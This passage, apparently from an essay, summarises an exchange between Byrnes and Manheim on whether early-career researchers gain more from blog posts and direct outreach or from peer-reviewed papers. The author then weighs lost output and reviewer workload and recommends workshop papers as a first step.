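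Byrnes replied that writing posts for neuroscientists and emailing them about their papers had made Byrnes better known among them than most people who had been in the field for two years, though Byrnes had published no peer-reviewed neuroscience. Manheim accepted this but said that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a doctorate, while many younger researchers have neither a doctorate nor a publication record. Manheim conceded that a preprint provides much of the benefit without the burden of review, though with less feedback.

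I think Manheim is right about the typical early-career researcher, and Byrnes is right about his own case. If writing for conferences halves someone's output, each result has to do at least twice as much good to make up for it. That seems plausible for an experiment that other people can build on, but less so for an early theoretical idea that only a dozen people are equipped to develop. Manheim's public-good argument also leaves out the time reviewers spend. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 alone took 188 working years. A four-page workshop paper takes less work to write and review, which makes it a reasonable first step for someone who has never written for reviewers, whether or not it reaches a main track.
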